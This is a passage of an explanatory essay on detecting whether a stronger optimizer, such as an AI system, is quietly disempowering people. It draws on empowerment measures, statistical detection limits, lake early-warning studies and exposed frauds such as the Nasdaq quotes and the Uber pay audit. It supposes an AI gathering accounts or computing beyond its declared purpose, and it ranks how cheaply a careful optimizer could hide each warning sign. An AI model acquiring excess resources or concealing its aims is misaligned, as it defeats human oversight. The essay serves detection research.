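A is the person's action and S′ is the state she perceives afterwards. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between them, which is how much an observer would learn, in bits, about her action from the later state. p(A) is how often she takes each action, and the formula uses the mix of actions that makes the mutual information largest. Empowerment therefore measures what she could do, regardless of what she usually does, and excludes any influence she cannot perceive.

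If each action always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct results. Suppose she has four buttons. If each has a different result, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of them do the same thing, there are three results and she has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. (She reaches this maximum by making the three results equally likely. Pressing all four buttons equally often would convey only 1.5 bits, because one result would come up half the time.) If every button does the same thing, she has 0 bits. Unreliable buttons also reduce empowerment. Two buttons with different results give 1 bit if they always work, but only about 0.5 if each produces the other's result 11% of the time.

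A related measure, which Turner and colleagues call POWER, is how well an agent could do from a given situation if it acted optimally, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose the agent chooses one of n results in a single step, and each result is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, depending on the goal. The best result is then worth n/(n + 1) on average.

| Distinct results | Empowerment (bits) | POWER in the one-step example |
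|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.990 |
| 50 | 5.64 | 0.980 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Someone who loses 50 of her 100 options loses one bit of empowerment but only about 0.01 of POWER, because one of the remaining options is usually nearly as good as the best one she lost. Her POWER falls much more when she loses the last few. An observer who measures only how well people could do may therefore see little change until most of their options are gone.

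Empowerment and POWER share a serious flaw, which is that both can be high when you can't get what you want. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* imagines an AI that gives you a remote control for the universe without telling you what the buttons do. Your empowerment is enormous because each button does something different, and your POWER is high because an optimal agent would know which one to press, even though you don't.

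Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a related result. In their example, a working set of controls is rewired so that pursuing any goal produces the result meant for a different one. An observer could still infer the person's goal from the result, so no information has been lost, yet she never achieves her goal. They also show that an assistant trying to maximize empowerment may give people wide influence over things they don't care about instead of controls that would get them everything they want. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a version of empowerment that counts only selected parts of the future. That would help with irrelevant choices if somebody selected the right parts, but not with the rewired controls.

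Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that only a measure of whether people can attain their goals gives a positive guarantee. For a deployed system, they propose using its logs to compare how often people who pursue a goal attain it with how often they would attain it by chance. Suppose a housing office lets each applicant ask for one of four districts. If 70% get the district they asked for, when random allocation would give it to 25%, their requests have a large effect. If that 70% falls to 27% over ten years, their requests have almost no effect, even though the form still lists four districts.

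The drop would not show that anyone's aims conflicted with the applicants', because three districts might have filled up. Floods, illness, old age and people's own choices also reduce what they can bring about. A man who sells his boat to pay for a house can no longer go sailing, but he isn't on the losing side of a conflict.

### The other side predicts you better than you predict it

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If the stake is £1 a round, a player who correctly predicts her opponent's choice 60% of the time gains an average of 20p a round. Her opponent can prevent this by tossing his coin instead of choosing a side, but few people can make their everyday choices at random. Similarly, a seller who can predict the most a customer would pay can charge almost that much.

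An investigator could measure the asymmetry by having both sides write down forecasts and comparing their accuracy with that of a simple rule. Suppose that guessing a customer will choose the more popular of two products is right 60% of the time, and a shopping site's predictions are right 80% of the time. The site then makes half as many errors as the simple rule. If the customer can predict the site's next offer no better than a simple rule would, the site has a clear advantage. The customer can test her own predictions, but to check the site's she would normally need its internal records or a regulator who could demand them.

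*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests that people are more disempowered when they are less able to predict important features of a system's behaviour. It compares an artist who can realize a particular vision with someone who prompts an AI system for pictures and picks the ones she likes. The second person may get good pictures, but she has less say in what they will be.

On its own, this asymmetry is weak evidence about aims. A doctor predicts the course of a patient's illness much better than the patient predicts the doctor's next decision, and a mother can usually tell what her toddler will do. As with Deep Blue, the stronger party may be hard to predict simply because it is more capable. The asymmetry is better evidence of how badly the weaker party would do in a conflict than of whether there is one.

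### Resources gather beyond the declared purpose

Twenty years of bank statements may not show whether a woman is saving for a yacht or a hospital, but if she says she is saving for a bicycle and has more than a million in the bank, they can show that her account is false. Similarly, an AI system that a firm uses to sort invoices doesn't need to create new user accounts or rent extra computers. If it does either, it may be pursuing another aim.

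To measure excess acquisition, somebody budgets for what the declared purpose requires, preferably before the work begins, and compares that budget with what the system or organization has acquired. Whoever writes the budget shouldn't rely on that system or organization for the figures, because anyone who wants a larger reserve can claim to need more.

Prudence can also produce large surpluses. Suppose a hospital's weekly blood use follows a bell curve with an average of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. To run short in only one week in a thousand, it must start each week with about 100 + 3.09 × 20 ≈ 162 units. An outsider who knew only the average would conclude that the hospital stocked 62% more blood than it needed. The invoice system's permissions may have an innocent explanation too, since a hurried administrator may have granted all of them rather than spend an afternoon working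 out which ones it needed.

One way to distinguish prudence from a conflict of aims is to remove the reason for caution. If a regional blood bank guarantees delivery within the hour, a hospital that kept extra blood for fear of shortages can safely reduce its stock. If the hospital keeps adding to its stock, there must be another explanation. The test is fair only if the guarantee is believable, and a hospital that has had a delivery fail may sensibly keep its reserve.

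### Comparing the signs

Several signs can strengthen a suspicion considerably, provided they don't share some other cause. Suppose an observer starts with a 10% probability of conflict and sees a sign that is twice as likely with a conflict as without one. Her estimate rises to about 18%. A second such sign, independent of the first, raises it to about 31%. But a drought can make a farmer's harvest respond less to his work and also reduce the number of crops he can grow, so once he has noticed the first effect, the second should add little to his suspicion that somebody is diverting the river.

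An observer also has to consider which signs a careful optimizer could avoid showing, and how much avoiding them would hinder it. For example, it can hide its forecasts with almost no effort, but giving up resources would slow its progress towards its aims. The rankings in this table are judgements rather than measurements, made on the assumption that the observer has done the checks described for each sign.

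| Sign | How well it separates conflict from bad luck (1 = best) | How cheaply a careful optimizer could avoid showing it (1 = cheapest) |
|---|---|---|
| Resources gather beyond the declared purpose | 1. Bad luck seldom gives the other side a surplus, though prudence often does. | 5. Giving up resources slows it down. Declaring a grander purpose is cheaper, if people accept it. |
| A proxy improves but the goal does not | 2. A gap that widens where nobody expects a check is hard to blame on luck. | 3. It can satisfy the checks it knows about, but unannounced checks force it to deliver the real goal. |
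| Outcomes respond less to what people want | 3. Shortages have the same effect, and shared preferences can hide who has influence. | 4. It can give way on matters it cares little about, but has to make real concessions on the rest. |
| Fewer outcomes are within reach | 4. Accidents, age and people's own choices close off options all the time. | 2. It can add trivial options, unless people count only the outcomes they care about. |
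| The other side predicts you better | 5. Helpful experts have the same advantage. | 1. It can keep its forecasts private and behave predictably in small things. |

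## How soon could a small, steady disadvantage be seen, and would that be in time?

All five signs take time to appear in anyone's records, because a small loss can look like ordinary bad luck for years. How long depends mostly on the edge, δ, which is the stronger party's advantage per round.

A player bets one stake a round on a game she believes is fair, but she wins with probability 1/2 − δ. On average she loses 2δ stakes a round, or 2δn stakes over n rounds. Luck spreads her actual result around that average with a standard deviation of about √n stakes. The expected loss grows in proportion to n, while the effect of luck grows only in proportion to √n, so the loss eventually becomes too large for luck to plausibly explain.

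She needs a rule for when to raise the alarm. In a fair game, she would be more than 1.645√n stakes down only 5% of the time, so she can use that as her threshold and accept 5% false alarms. If she also wants an 80% chance of catching a real edge, her expected loss must exceed the threshold by another 0.842√n, because a quantity that follows a bell curve falls more than 0.842 standard deviations short of its average only 20% of the time. The number of rounds she needs therefore satisfies

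2δn = (1.645 + 0.842)√n,

which gives n ≈ 1.55/δ². By then, her expected loss is about 3.1/δ stakes.

| Edge δ | Chance of winning a round | Rounds needed | Expected loss by then (stakes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45% | 620 | 62 |
| 0.01 | 49% | 15,500 | 309 |
| 0.001 | 49.9% | 1.55 million | 3,090 |

An edge ten times smaller takes a hundred times as long to detect, and the player loses ten times as much money in the meantime. If she starts with 100 stakes, she will probably run out of money before this test is likely to detect an edge smaller than about 0.03.

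The same equation limits how much a hidden opponent can take without a high risk of detection. Over a fixed number of rounds T, the test has at least an 80% chance of detecting any edge that costs her more than about 2.5√T stakes in total. That is 250 stakes over 10,000 rounds, or 2.5% of the money she bets, and 2,500 stakes over a million rounds, or 0.25%. As the record gets longer, the loss that can escape detection grows in total but shrinks as a share of the money she bets.

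### Pooled records, moving baselines and repeated tests

Most losses in ordinary life are harder to detect than this, because luck is larger relative to the loss. Detecting a loss takes about 6.2 × (s/d)² rounds, where d is the average loss per round and s is the standard deviation of the results. Suppose a supermarket's new pricing system costs a household an extra £10 a month, and the household's spending normally varies by about £300 a month. Using only its own accounts, the household would need about 5,600 months, or more than 460 years, to detect the loss.

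If 1,000 households with the same problem pooled their accounts, they would have enough data in under six months. The group would still lose about £56,000 before it was likely to find out, but that is only £56 per household. Uber drivers have pooled their records for an audit in much the same way.

This assumes that the households' good and bad months are independent, but a cold winter raises everybody's bills together. If any two households' spending in a given month has a correlation of just 0.01, then 1,000 households provide only as much information as 91 independent ones, and the wait rises to about five years. Even a million would provide no more than 100 independent ones, so recruiting more soon stops helping. Comparing them with households that shop elsewhere, which have the same winters, would help more. Pooling can also hide a loss if the process treats people differently. If the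 system charges half the households £10 more and the other half £10 less, the average does not change.

A moving baseline can make a disadvantage even harder to detect. If the edge in the betting game grows by 0.001 a year and the player compares each year's results only with the previous year's, she needs about 3.1 million rounds a year to notice the change. (This is twice the figure in the table because luck affects the baseline year too.) If she instead compares her results with records from before the decline began, then after ten years she is looking for an edge of 0.01, and about 31,000 rounds a year are enough.

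People who watch many things at once need stricter thresholds. Someone who tests 20 fair games at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing each game at 0.25% brings the overall risk back to about 5%, but she then needs a little over twice as many rounds to find a real edge. With 1,000 games, she needs about 3.6 times as many. That increase is fairly small, but the correction works only if she counts every test she ran.

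Checking the same record repeatedly causes a similar problem. If the player applies her 5% rule after every round, even a fair game is certain to cross the threshold if she plays for long enough. Sequential tests allow for this. One of the best known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. To look for an edge of 0.05, the player adds 0.95 to a running score after each loss and subtracts 1.05 after each win, but never lets the score fall below zero. Starting from zero, two losses followed by two wins take the score to 0.95, 1.90, 0.85 and then 0. The score tends to drift up if the edge is 0.05, whereas in a fair game it tends to drift down and keeps returning to zero.

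If she raises the alarm when her CUSUM score reaches 40, she will have a false alarm about once in 10,000 fair rounds and will detect an edge of 0.05 after about 600 rounds on average. CUSUM is most useful when a fair game becomes unfair. If the edge begins after 10,000 fair rounds and she tests her total since the start, the fair rounds dilute the loss, and she needs about 2,800 more rounds for an 80% chance of noticing. The fair rounds hardly affect the CUSUM score, so CUSUM still takes about 600 rounds on average. A higher threshold would make false alarms rarer but detection slower.

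### Trading against people who know more

Market makers face this problem every day. They offer to buy a share at one price, the bid, and to sell it at a slightly higher one, the ask. Some customers know something about the company that the market maker doesn't, but the orders are anonymous. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) explains how a market maker can stay in business without identifying those customers.

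Suppose a share is worth either £90 or £110, with equal probability, and one customer in five knows which. The other four buy or sell at random. A customer has a 60% chance of buying if the share is worth £110 and a 40% chance if it is worth £90. A request to buy should therefore raise the market maker's estimate of its value from £100 to £102, so she sets her ask there. By the same reasoning, she sets her bid at £98. She loses £8 to each informed customer and gains £2, on average, from each of the others. There are four times as many of the others, so she breaks even.

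A market maker has to know roughly how common informed customers are, but not who they are. Uninformed customers pay for her protection against losses to informed ones, and they may not realize it. Glosten and Milgrom show that returns calculated from past trade prices overstate what an ordinary investor can earn by roughly the amount that investor should expect to lose to insiders.

The total cost to uninformed traders has a limit similar to the √T bound. Insiders' trades move the price towards the share's true value, so their advantage shrinks as they trade. Glosten and Milgrom prove that the square of the average spread (the gap between bid and ask), multiplied by the number of trades, has an expected value below a fixed limit, whatever the insiders do. A hundred times as many trades therefore raises the limit on the total cost only about tenfold.

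If insiders are too numerous or too well informed, the market maker may find no prices at which she can break even, and trading stops. She then stops learning what the insiders know, because she was learning it from the trades. The market stays closed until the insiders leave or some of their information comes out another way. It can be sensible to stop playing when you suspect you are at a disadvantage, but you then lose the evidence that could confirm it.

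Spotting informed trading as it happens is harder than charging for the average risk of it. Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2015), in *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?*, tested the standard measures on trades they knew to be informed, which were purchases that activist investors later disclosed in regulatory filings. On days when the activists were buying, the measures indicated less informed trading than usual, even though the purchases pushed prices up. The activists chose days when the shares were easy to trade, and they used limit orders, which name a price and wait for someone to accept it.

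The waiting times in the table are for an edge that stays the same in every round. A party that can choose when and how to use its advantage may stay hidden for much longer.

### Does a point of no return announce itself?

Some systems become measurably less stable before they pass a point of no return, and ecologists have studied this in lakes. A shallow lake can be clear and full of plants or murky and full of algae. As fertilizer washes in from farms, the lake may stay clear for years and then suddenly turn murky. Reducing the fertilizer to the level just before the change may not restore the lake, because the murky state sustains itself.

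In theory, a system approaching this kind of threshold recovers from small disturbances more and more slowly, which is called critical slowing down. A simple model is dx/dt = r − x², where x is the state of the system and r represents outside conditions, falling as they slowly get worse. While r is positive, the system settles at x = √r and recovers from a small push at a rate of 2√r. If r falls from 1 to 0.01, recovery takes ten times as long. Once r falls below zero, there is no nearby state where the system can settle, and it moves towards a distant one.

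Observers seldom get to push a whole lake, but weather and chance push it all the time. Let x now be the system's distance from its resting point. At each step, the system keeps a fraction a of that distance and receives a random shock:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise.

If the shocks have variance σ² and the variance of x has settled at V, then V = a²V + σ², so V = σ²/(1 − a²).

| a | Variance of x | Steps until half of a push has gone |
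|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33σ² | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.3σ² | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 50σ² | 69 |

As a approaches 1, shocks of the same size produce larger and longer swings. An observer can therefore look for rising variance or for rising autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each value and the next. In this model, the autocorrelation equals a.

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a whole lake. Small plankton-eating fish dominated it at first. Over three years, the ecologists gradually added largemouth bass, which eat those fish, and left a neighbouring lake alone for comparison. Sensors in both lakes measured chlorophyll, which indicates the amount of algae, every five minutes. In the lake with added bass, variance rose and recovery slowed more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

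Carpenter and colleagues stress that their conditions were ideal. They knew what was driving the change, they applied it slowly compared with how fast plankton respond, and they had a second lake with the same weather. The warnings came while the change was under way, and the experiment did not test whether anyone could still have reversed it.

Later experiments came closer to practical use. In *Whole-ecosystem test of early warnings for cyanobacteria blooms* (2015), Carpenter, Batt and colleagues added nutrients to two lakes and monitored them with a sequential test. In one lake, both variability and autocorrelation rose more than 55 days before a bloom. In the other, which had no bloom, autocorrelation rose after about two weeks, but variability didn't rise until late in the experiment. An observer who relied on autocorrelation alone would have had a false alarm.

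In another experiment, ecologists stopped adding nutrients to a lake as soon as the warnings appeared. According to UVA Today's *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms*, the algae soon declined, while a lake that continued to receive nutrients had a large bloom. The warning came just over two weeks before that bloom, which was enough time because the ecologists could cut off the nutrients at once.

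Many causes of decline are slow to reverse. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010) describes a computer model of a fishery in which warning indicators rose sharply only after an ecological shift had begun. Managers could still avert the shift by cutting fishing quickly, but the warning usually came too late if they had to rely on a slow remedy, such as restoring shoreline habitat.

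### Collapses without warnings, and warnings without collapses

Some systems change suddenly without first becoming slower to recover from disturbances. The theory behind the usual warning signs pictures the system as a ball in a smooth valley whose floor flattens before the valley disappears. *Regime Shifts in Ecological Systems Can Occur with No Warning* (Hastings and Wysham, 2010) argues that many ecosystems have no such smooth landscape and so won't show those signs. A run of random disturbances can also push a stable system into a different state, and conditions can change faster than the system can respond. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) describes models in which recovery speeds up before the change, so variance and autocorrelation fall instead of rising.

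False alarms are just as much of a problem. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, took three records and fitted two models to each, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a collapse. They simulated 500 new records from each model and checked how well two tests could tell them apart. One test looked for rising variance, and the other compared how well the two models fitted. With false alarms set at 5%, the tests caught these shares of the collapses:

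| Record | Observations | Rising variance | Comparison of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Antarctic ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

An observer learns nothing from a test that flags 5% of stable systems and 5% of collapsing ones. Comparing models worked much better, partly because the simulated records came from the same equations the test was fitting. An observer of a real system wouldn't have that advantage.

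Studying only past collapses can also make the indicators look more reliable than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations in conditions that never got worse. A few hundred died out by chance. Variance and autocorrelation had often risen just before these collapses. A population that crosses the threshold by chance usually does so in a quick run of bad steps, which increases both statistics. A researcher who studied only the collapses would conclude that the indicators had worked, although nothing had been pushing these populations towards a threshold.

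*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) avoided this bias by including records with no collapse. It used plankton data from nine lakes, with 44 series that led up to a critical transition (the kind of sudden shift the theory describes) and 242 that did not. The best group of methods classified yearly series correctly 71% of the time, but the uncertainty range was so wide (47% to 87%) that it may have done no better than chance. A widely used older method was right only 29% of the time.

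One version of a machine-learning model in the same study flagged 92% of the monthly series that were heading for a transition, but also 80% of those that weren't. An observer who thinks there is a 10% chance of a transition should therefore raise her estimate to only about 11% after an alarm from this model. Critical transitions were also uncommon. O'Brien and colleagues examined total plant plankton and total animal plankton in each lake, and only four of those 18 records met their criteria for one.

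### From lakes to societies

Researchers have looked for early warnings in human systems too, but it is doubtful that the method would work for a society that is losing influence to an optimization process. One of several reasons is a shortage of data, since many national statistics come out only once a year. With 30 yearly figures and a true autocorrelation of 0.7, an estimate could easily fall anywhere between about 0.45 and 0.95. At 0.45, half of a shock disappears within a year, while at 0.95 that takes more than 13 years. The estimate could therefore suggest either a resilient society or one close to a tipping point.

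Observers would also have to choose what to measure. Gsell and colleagues (2016) analysed ecosystem records and concluded that people need to know the mechanism behind a change in advance to identify the right variables to monitor. Nobody knows the mechanism by which humans would lose influence, and the loss might first affect wages, court rulings or how often ministers overrule their advisers. If AI spreads through the economy within a few years, yearly figures may also be too infrequent to show any slowing. There are few fair historical tests, because historians write more about the states that collapsed than about those that had similar troubles and survived.

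A society might also lose its influence without any sudden change. RAND has proposed a formal definition of the end state, but people could approach it slowly, through what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. Critical slowing down might then never appear, even though the loss had become irreversible. Suppose a city lets AI systems run its water supply, and the engineers who could run it by hand retire one by one. When the last of them leaves, the city can no longer take back control, but the taps work as well as they did the day before. People could see this coming from a yearly count of the engineers, but not from records of water pressure.

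## How have hidden schemes in institutions been found from their records?

Investigators of hidden schemes also need to find the right record, and the suspect is often the one who keeps it. Researchers have still uncovered several schemes by working out what honest records would look like and finding that the real ones differed.

### Prices with missing fractions

In the early 1990s, American share prices moved in eighths of a dollar. On Nasdaq, the country's second-largest stock market, several dealers competed to trade each stock. Most small investors bought at the lowest ask and sold at the highest bid, so the gap between those two prices, called the inside spread, was a large part of their trading costs.

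If each NASDAQ dealer had set prices independently, odd eighths such as $20⅛ should have appeared regularly alongside even ones such as $20¼. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that odd eighths were almost absent from the quotes for 70 of 100 actively traded shares, including Apple's. Without odd eighths, the inside spread, which is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, cannot fall below 25 cents. They tested several innocent explanations, including differences in trading activity and a theory that traders use rounder prices to save time bargaining, but none explained the pattern. According to Vanderbilt University's *Even Eighths Seemed Odd*, the two economists found the pattern by accident, when Christie was still a junior academic.

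The US Department of Justice's case against 24 dealers, *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996), revealed the rule behind the pattern. A dealer whose own bid and ask were at least 75 cents apart was supposed to quote only in even eighths. To use an odd eighth, the dealer first had to narrow that gap, which increased the risk of having to make an unwanted trade. Traders testified that the rule was at least three decades old, but none could say how it began. The department found no evidence of an express agreement. Dealers enforced the rule with angry phone calls and by refusing to trade with anyone who broke it.

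Some economists doubted that the dealers were colluding. The Financial Economists Roundtable, a group of finance scholars, was sceptical that Nasdaq dealers could keep up effective collusion. Paul Godek argued in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* that "preference trading" could explain the missing fractions. Brokers often sent orders to a favoured dealer who matched the best price, so a dealer who offered a better price might gain little business.

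The SEC found that the same dealers used odd and even eighths about equally when they traded the same shares on Instinet, an anonymous system whose prices the public could not see. This shows the dealers had no general dislike of odd eighths. It does not refute Godek's theory, because a better price might have attracted business on Instinet even if it attracted little on Nasdaq. The phone calls and what happened when the study became public are harder to explain with his theory.

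Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) found that nearly all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft adopted odd eighths in unison. It also found that average inside spreads in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft fell by nearly half on 27 May alone. More than 100 dealer representatives had met three days earlier to discuss wide spreads, so publicity may not have been the only cause. But it is hard to think of an ordinary change in business conditions that would have moved so many competitors at once. The Department of Justice found that the average inside spread across 224 heavily traded shares fell from 44 cents in December 1993 to 32 cents in March 1996.

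The rule had never been a secret within the industry. The dealers' own regulator knew of it by 1990 but did not investigate. Investors eventually received a settlement of $1.027 billion, according to PLANSPONSOR's *NASDAQ Settlement Checks Are In the Mail* (2000). The settlement covered trades from May 1989 onwards, so it left out most of the three decades. The 37 firms that paid denied any wrongdoing, CBS News reported. In a separate settlement, the 24 dealers agreed to record and listen to a sample of their traders' phone calls without telling the traders which calls.

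### Lucky dates, identical answers and smooth returns

A stock option lets an executive buy shares later at the price on the day of the award, so a low price that day makes the option more valuable. If companies choose award dates without hindsight, share prices should not regularly fall just before an award and rise just after it. In 1997 the economist David Yermack found that prices tended to rise after awards to chief executives, and he suspected that companies were making awards shortly before they released good news.

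In 2005 another economist, Erik Lie, found that prices also tended to fall before unscheduled awards, and that part of the pattern came from movements in the whole stock market. An executive may know that her company is about to announce good news, but she can't know the market is about to rise. Lie concluded that some companies were choosing the award dates afterwards, when they could look back for a low price. His data began in 1992, so the practice may have gone on for a decade or more.

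In August 2002, a new rule made a test possible by requiring US companies to report awards within two business days, which left little time to backdate them. Randall Heron and Lie reported in 2007 that the pattern had largely disappeared for awards reported on time but persisted for those reported late. By then, authorities were investigating many companies.

In a 2003 study, the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt used several years of test records from the 1990s to look for Chicago teachers who had altered their pupils' answers. Pupils who learn a lot in one year should keep much of the gain, and they shouldn't all give the same unlikely run of answers. Jacob and Levitt therefore looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell the next, and whose answer sheets were suspiciously similar. Either sign could have an innocent cause, such as a good teacher followed by a poor one,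 but the combination was harder to explain.

The school system then retested some classes and kept the answer sheets away from their teachers. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classes but held steady in classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers. A teacher who knew about the statistical test could have evaded part of it by changing different answers for different pupils, but she couldn't have altered a retest that somebody else controlled.

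The case of the financier Bernard Madoff shows that a convincing anomaly is not always enough to expose a scheme. Madoff said he bought shares and used options on a share index to limit his losses. A fund that did this should still have lost money in some of the market's bad months, but he reported steady gains and hardly any losses. Harry Markopolos, who worked for a rival firm that wanted to match those returns, also calculated that too few index options existed for a fund of that size to follow this strategy.

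Markopolos warned the SEC about Madoff several times, most fully in a 2005 memorandum. SEC staff examined Madoff's firm, but Madoff gave them false records, and they did not confirm with outside parties that his trades had taken place. By Madoff's own account, the fraud had begun in the early 1990s. It ended in December 2008, when a financial crisis led his investors to try to withdraw more money than he had.

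### How Uber drivers pooled their records

In Britain, Uber used to base fares on time and distance and keep a fixed share of each fare, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, in which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip. Drivers could not see the fare in the app, and Uber barred them from asking passengers about it. One driver who asked learned that his passenger had paid £64, of which he received £32. But a driver can't tell from one trip what Uber usually keeps.

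UK law allows people to demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, used this right on drivers' behalf to obtain their files from Uber. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed the files of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The files contained passengers' fares but no trip IDs, so the researchers matched fares with payments by their times. They used the drivers' records from before dynamic pricing as a null model.

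| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's cut, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's cut, median | 25% | 29% |
| Real pay per hour, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Real pay per hour, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| What Uber kept per hour of driving, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after it. They do not subtract drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance.

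When the press reported that Uber's cut could reach 47%, a spokesman had already said that this was not the case when averaged over a week, and that the company's share had been stable for many years. The audit's mean figures are consistent with his statement, but an average of percentages can understate Uber's share of the total money. Suppose Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. Its average cut is 25%, yet it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%. Binns and colleagues found that Uber did tend to take a larger percentage of higher fares. On some trips it took more than half, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

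It is less clear how much dynamic pricing contributed to the fall in hourly pay. Real pay fell by 14% if waiting time counts as work, but by only 3% if it doesn't, so about four-fifths of the fall came from drivers spending a larger share of their time waiting. Some drivers blamed Uber for recruiting too many people, but weaker demand could have had the same effect. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes like these. A change in who was driving can't fully explain the fall, because 93 of the 114 drivers with records throughout the two years earned less per hour after Uber introduced dynamic pricing.

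Drivers' experience also became a poorer guide to what a trip would pay. The researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in the next. Trips from 2021 predicted 2022 pay well, but trips from 2022 predicted 2023 pay worse than guessing the average would have. Trips from 2023 then predicted 2024 pay well, so pay had not become random, and drivers who kept working could in time learn the new pattern. Trips from as far back as 2016 and 2017 also predicted 2023 pay fairly well, which suggests that changes in how Uber kept its records may explain part of the break between 2022 and 2023.

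The sample was a small share of the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and all of them were volunteers. Drivers with a grievance may have been more likely to sign up, which could exaggerate both the fall in pay and the rise in the median cut. This bias would not account for the trips on which Uber kept more than half the fare, because those appear in the company's own files. The files also lack the true fares between February 2022 and February 2023, so the comparison of Uber's cut leaves out the year just before dynamic pricing.

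In December 2024, Uber began showing drivers its average cut for each week. It still did not show them its cut on each trip, and without that, drivers could not see that it was taking more from the higher fares.

### What made detection possible

All these investigators could estimate what the records would look like without a scheme, and most of them compared many people's records. An investor who paid a 25-cent spread on Apple shares had no reason to suspect anything, because a competitive market can produce a spread of that size. The absence of prices in odd eighths of a dollar became suspicious only when somebody looked at thousands of quotes. Comparing people's records also shows who is losing. Binns and colleagues, for example, found that most drivers had lost but some had gained.

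Investigators also needed records that the suspect did not fully control, though these could be the suspect's own. Nasdaq dealers had recorded many of their phone calls in the ordinary course of business, and the Department of Justice obtained about 4,500 hours of tape. Uber held the drivers' data, but the law required it to hand the data over. In both cases, the suspect had created the records for another purpose and could not easily withhold them later. Madoff's paperwork was much less useful because he could forge it for the people who asked to see it.

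Suspects can evade some tests more easily than others. A dealer could add a few odd eighths to quotes that didn't affect the inside spread, and a study that only counted fractions might find nothing wrong. But if investigators measured the spread itself, dealers could improve the result only by charging investors less. Similarly, the two-day rule for stock options worked because a company that obeyed it had little opportunity to choose a date with hindsight.

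Finally, somebody outside the scheme needed a reason to look. Academics can build careers on a surprising finding, Markopolos's employer wanted to compete with Madoff, and Worker Info Exchange campaigns for drivers. Such motives can also lead people to see wrongdoing where there is none, so others need to be able to check their work. Binns and colleagues published their data and code, which makes checking easier.

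Statistical analysis is only one way to uncover fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported frauds in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that detection depended on employees, journalists and industry regulators rather than on more obvious candidates, such as investors, auditors and the SEC. People were more likely to expose a fraud if they had access to information or stood to receive a financial reward. An employee who sees a colleague forge an invoice can recognise the fraud without modelling what honest records would look like. But if a process harms people without anyone planning it, there may be no such witness to report it.

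### How many schemes go undetected?

A list of exposed schemes is a biased sample because it omits schemes that produced no visible anomaly and those whose anomalies nobody examined. The conditions that made detection possible in the known cases may also have been present in many undetected ones. To estimate the number of undetected schemes, researchers need a group in which detection suddenly became much more likely for reasons unrelated to the amount of wrongdoing.

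The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. It also audited about a fifth of large US public companies. When Andersen collapsed, these companies had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for problems they might otherwise inherit. Journalists and investors were also suspicious of these companies. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared the frauds detected at these companies with those detected at other companies. They counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so that the new scrutiny could not have deterred them.

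Let F be the share of companies committing fraud, and d the chance that a fraud is detected in normal conditions. The calculation assumes that F was the same for Andersen's clients as for other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients. Then

detected fraud at other companies / detected fraud at former Andersen clients = (F × d) / (F × 1) = d.

For example, if investigators found fraud at 3% of former Andersen clients and 1% of other companies, d would be one-third. From the actual data, Dyck and colleagues estimate that 33% of frauds are detected, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. They also estimate that about 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

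The true detection rate could be lower. If the extra scrutiny exposed only 80% of the frauds at former Andersen clients, the example would imply a rate of about 27% elsewhere. The Enron scandal probably increased scrutiny of other companies too, which would also make the estimate of normal detection too high. Dyck and colleagues therefore treat their figure as an upper bound.

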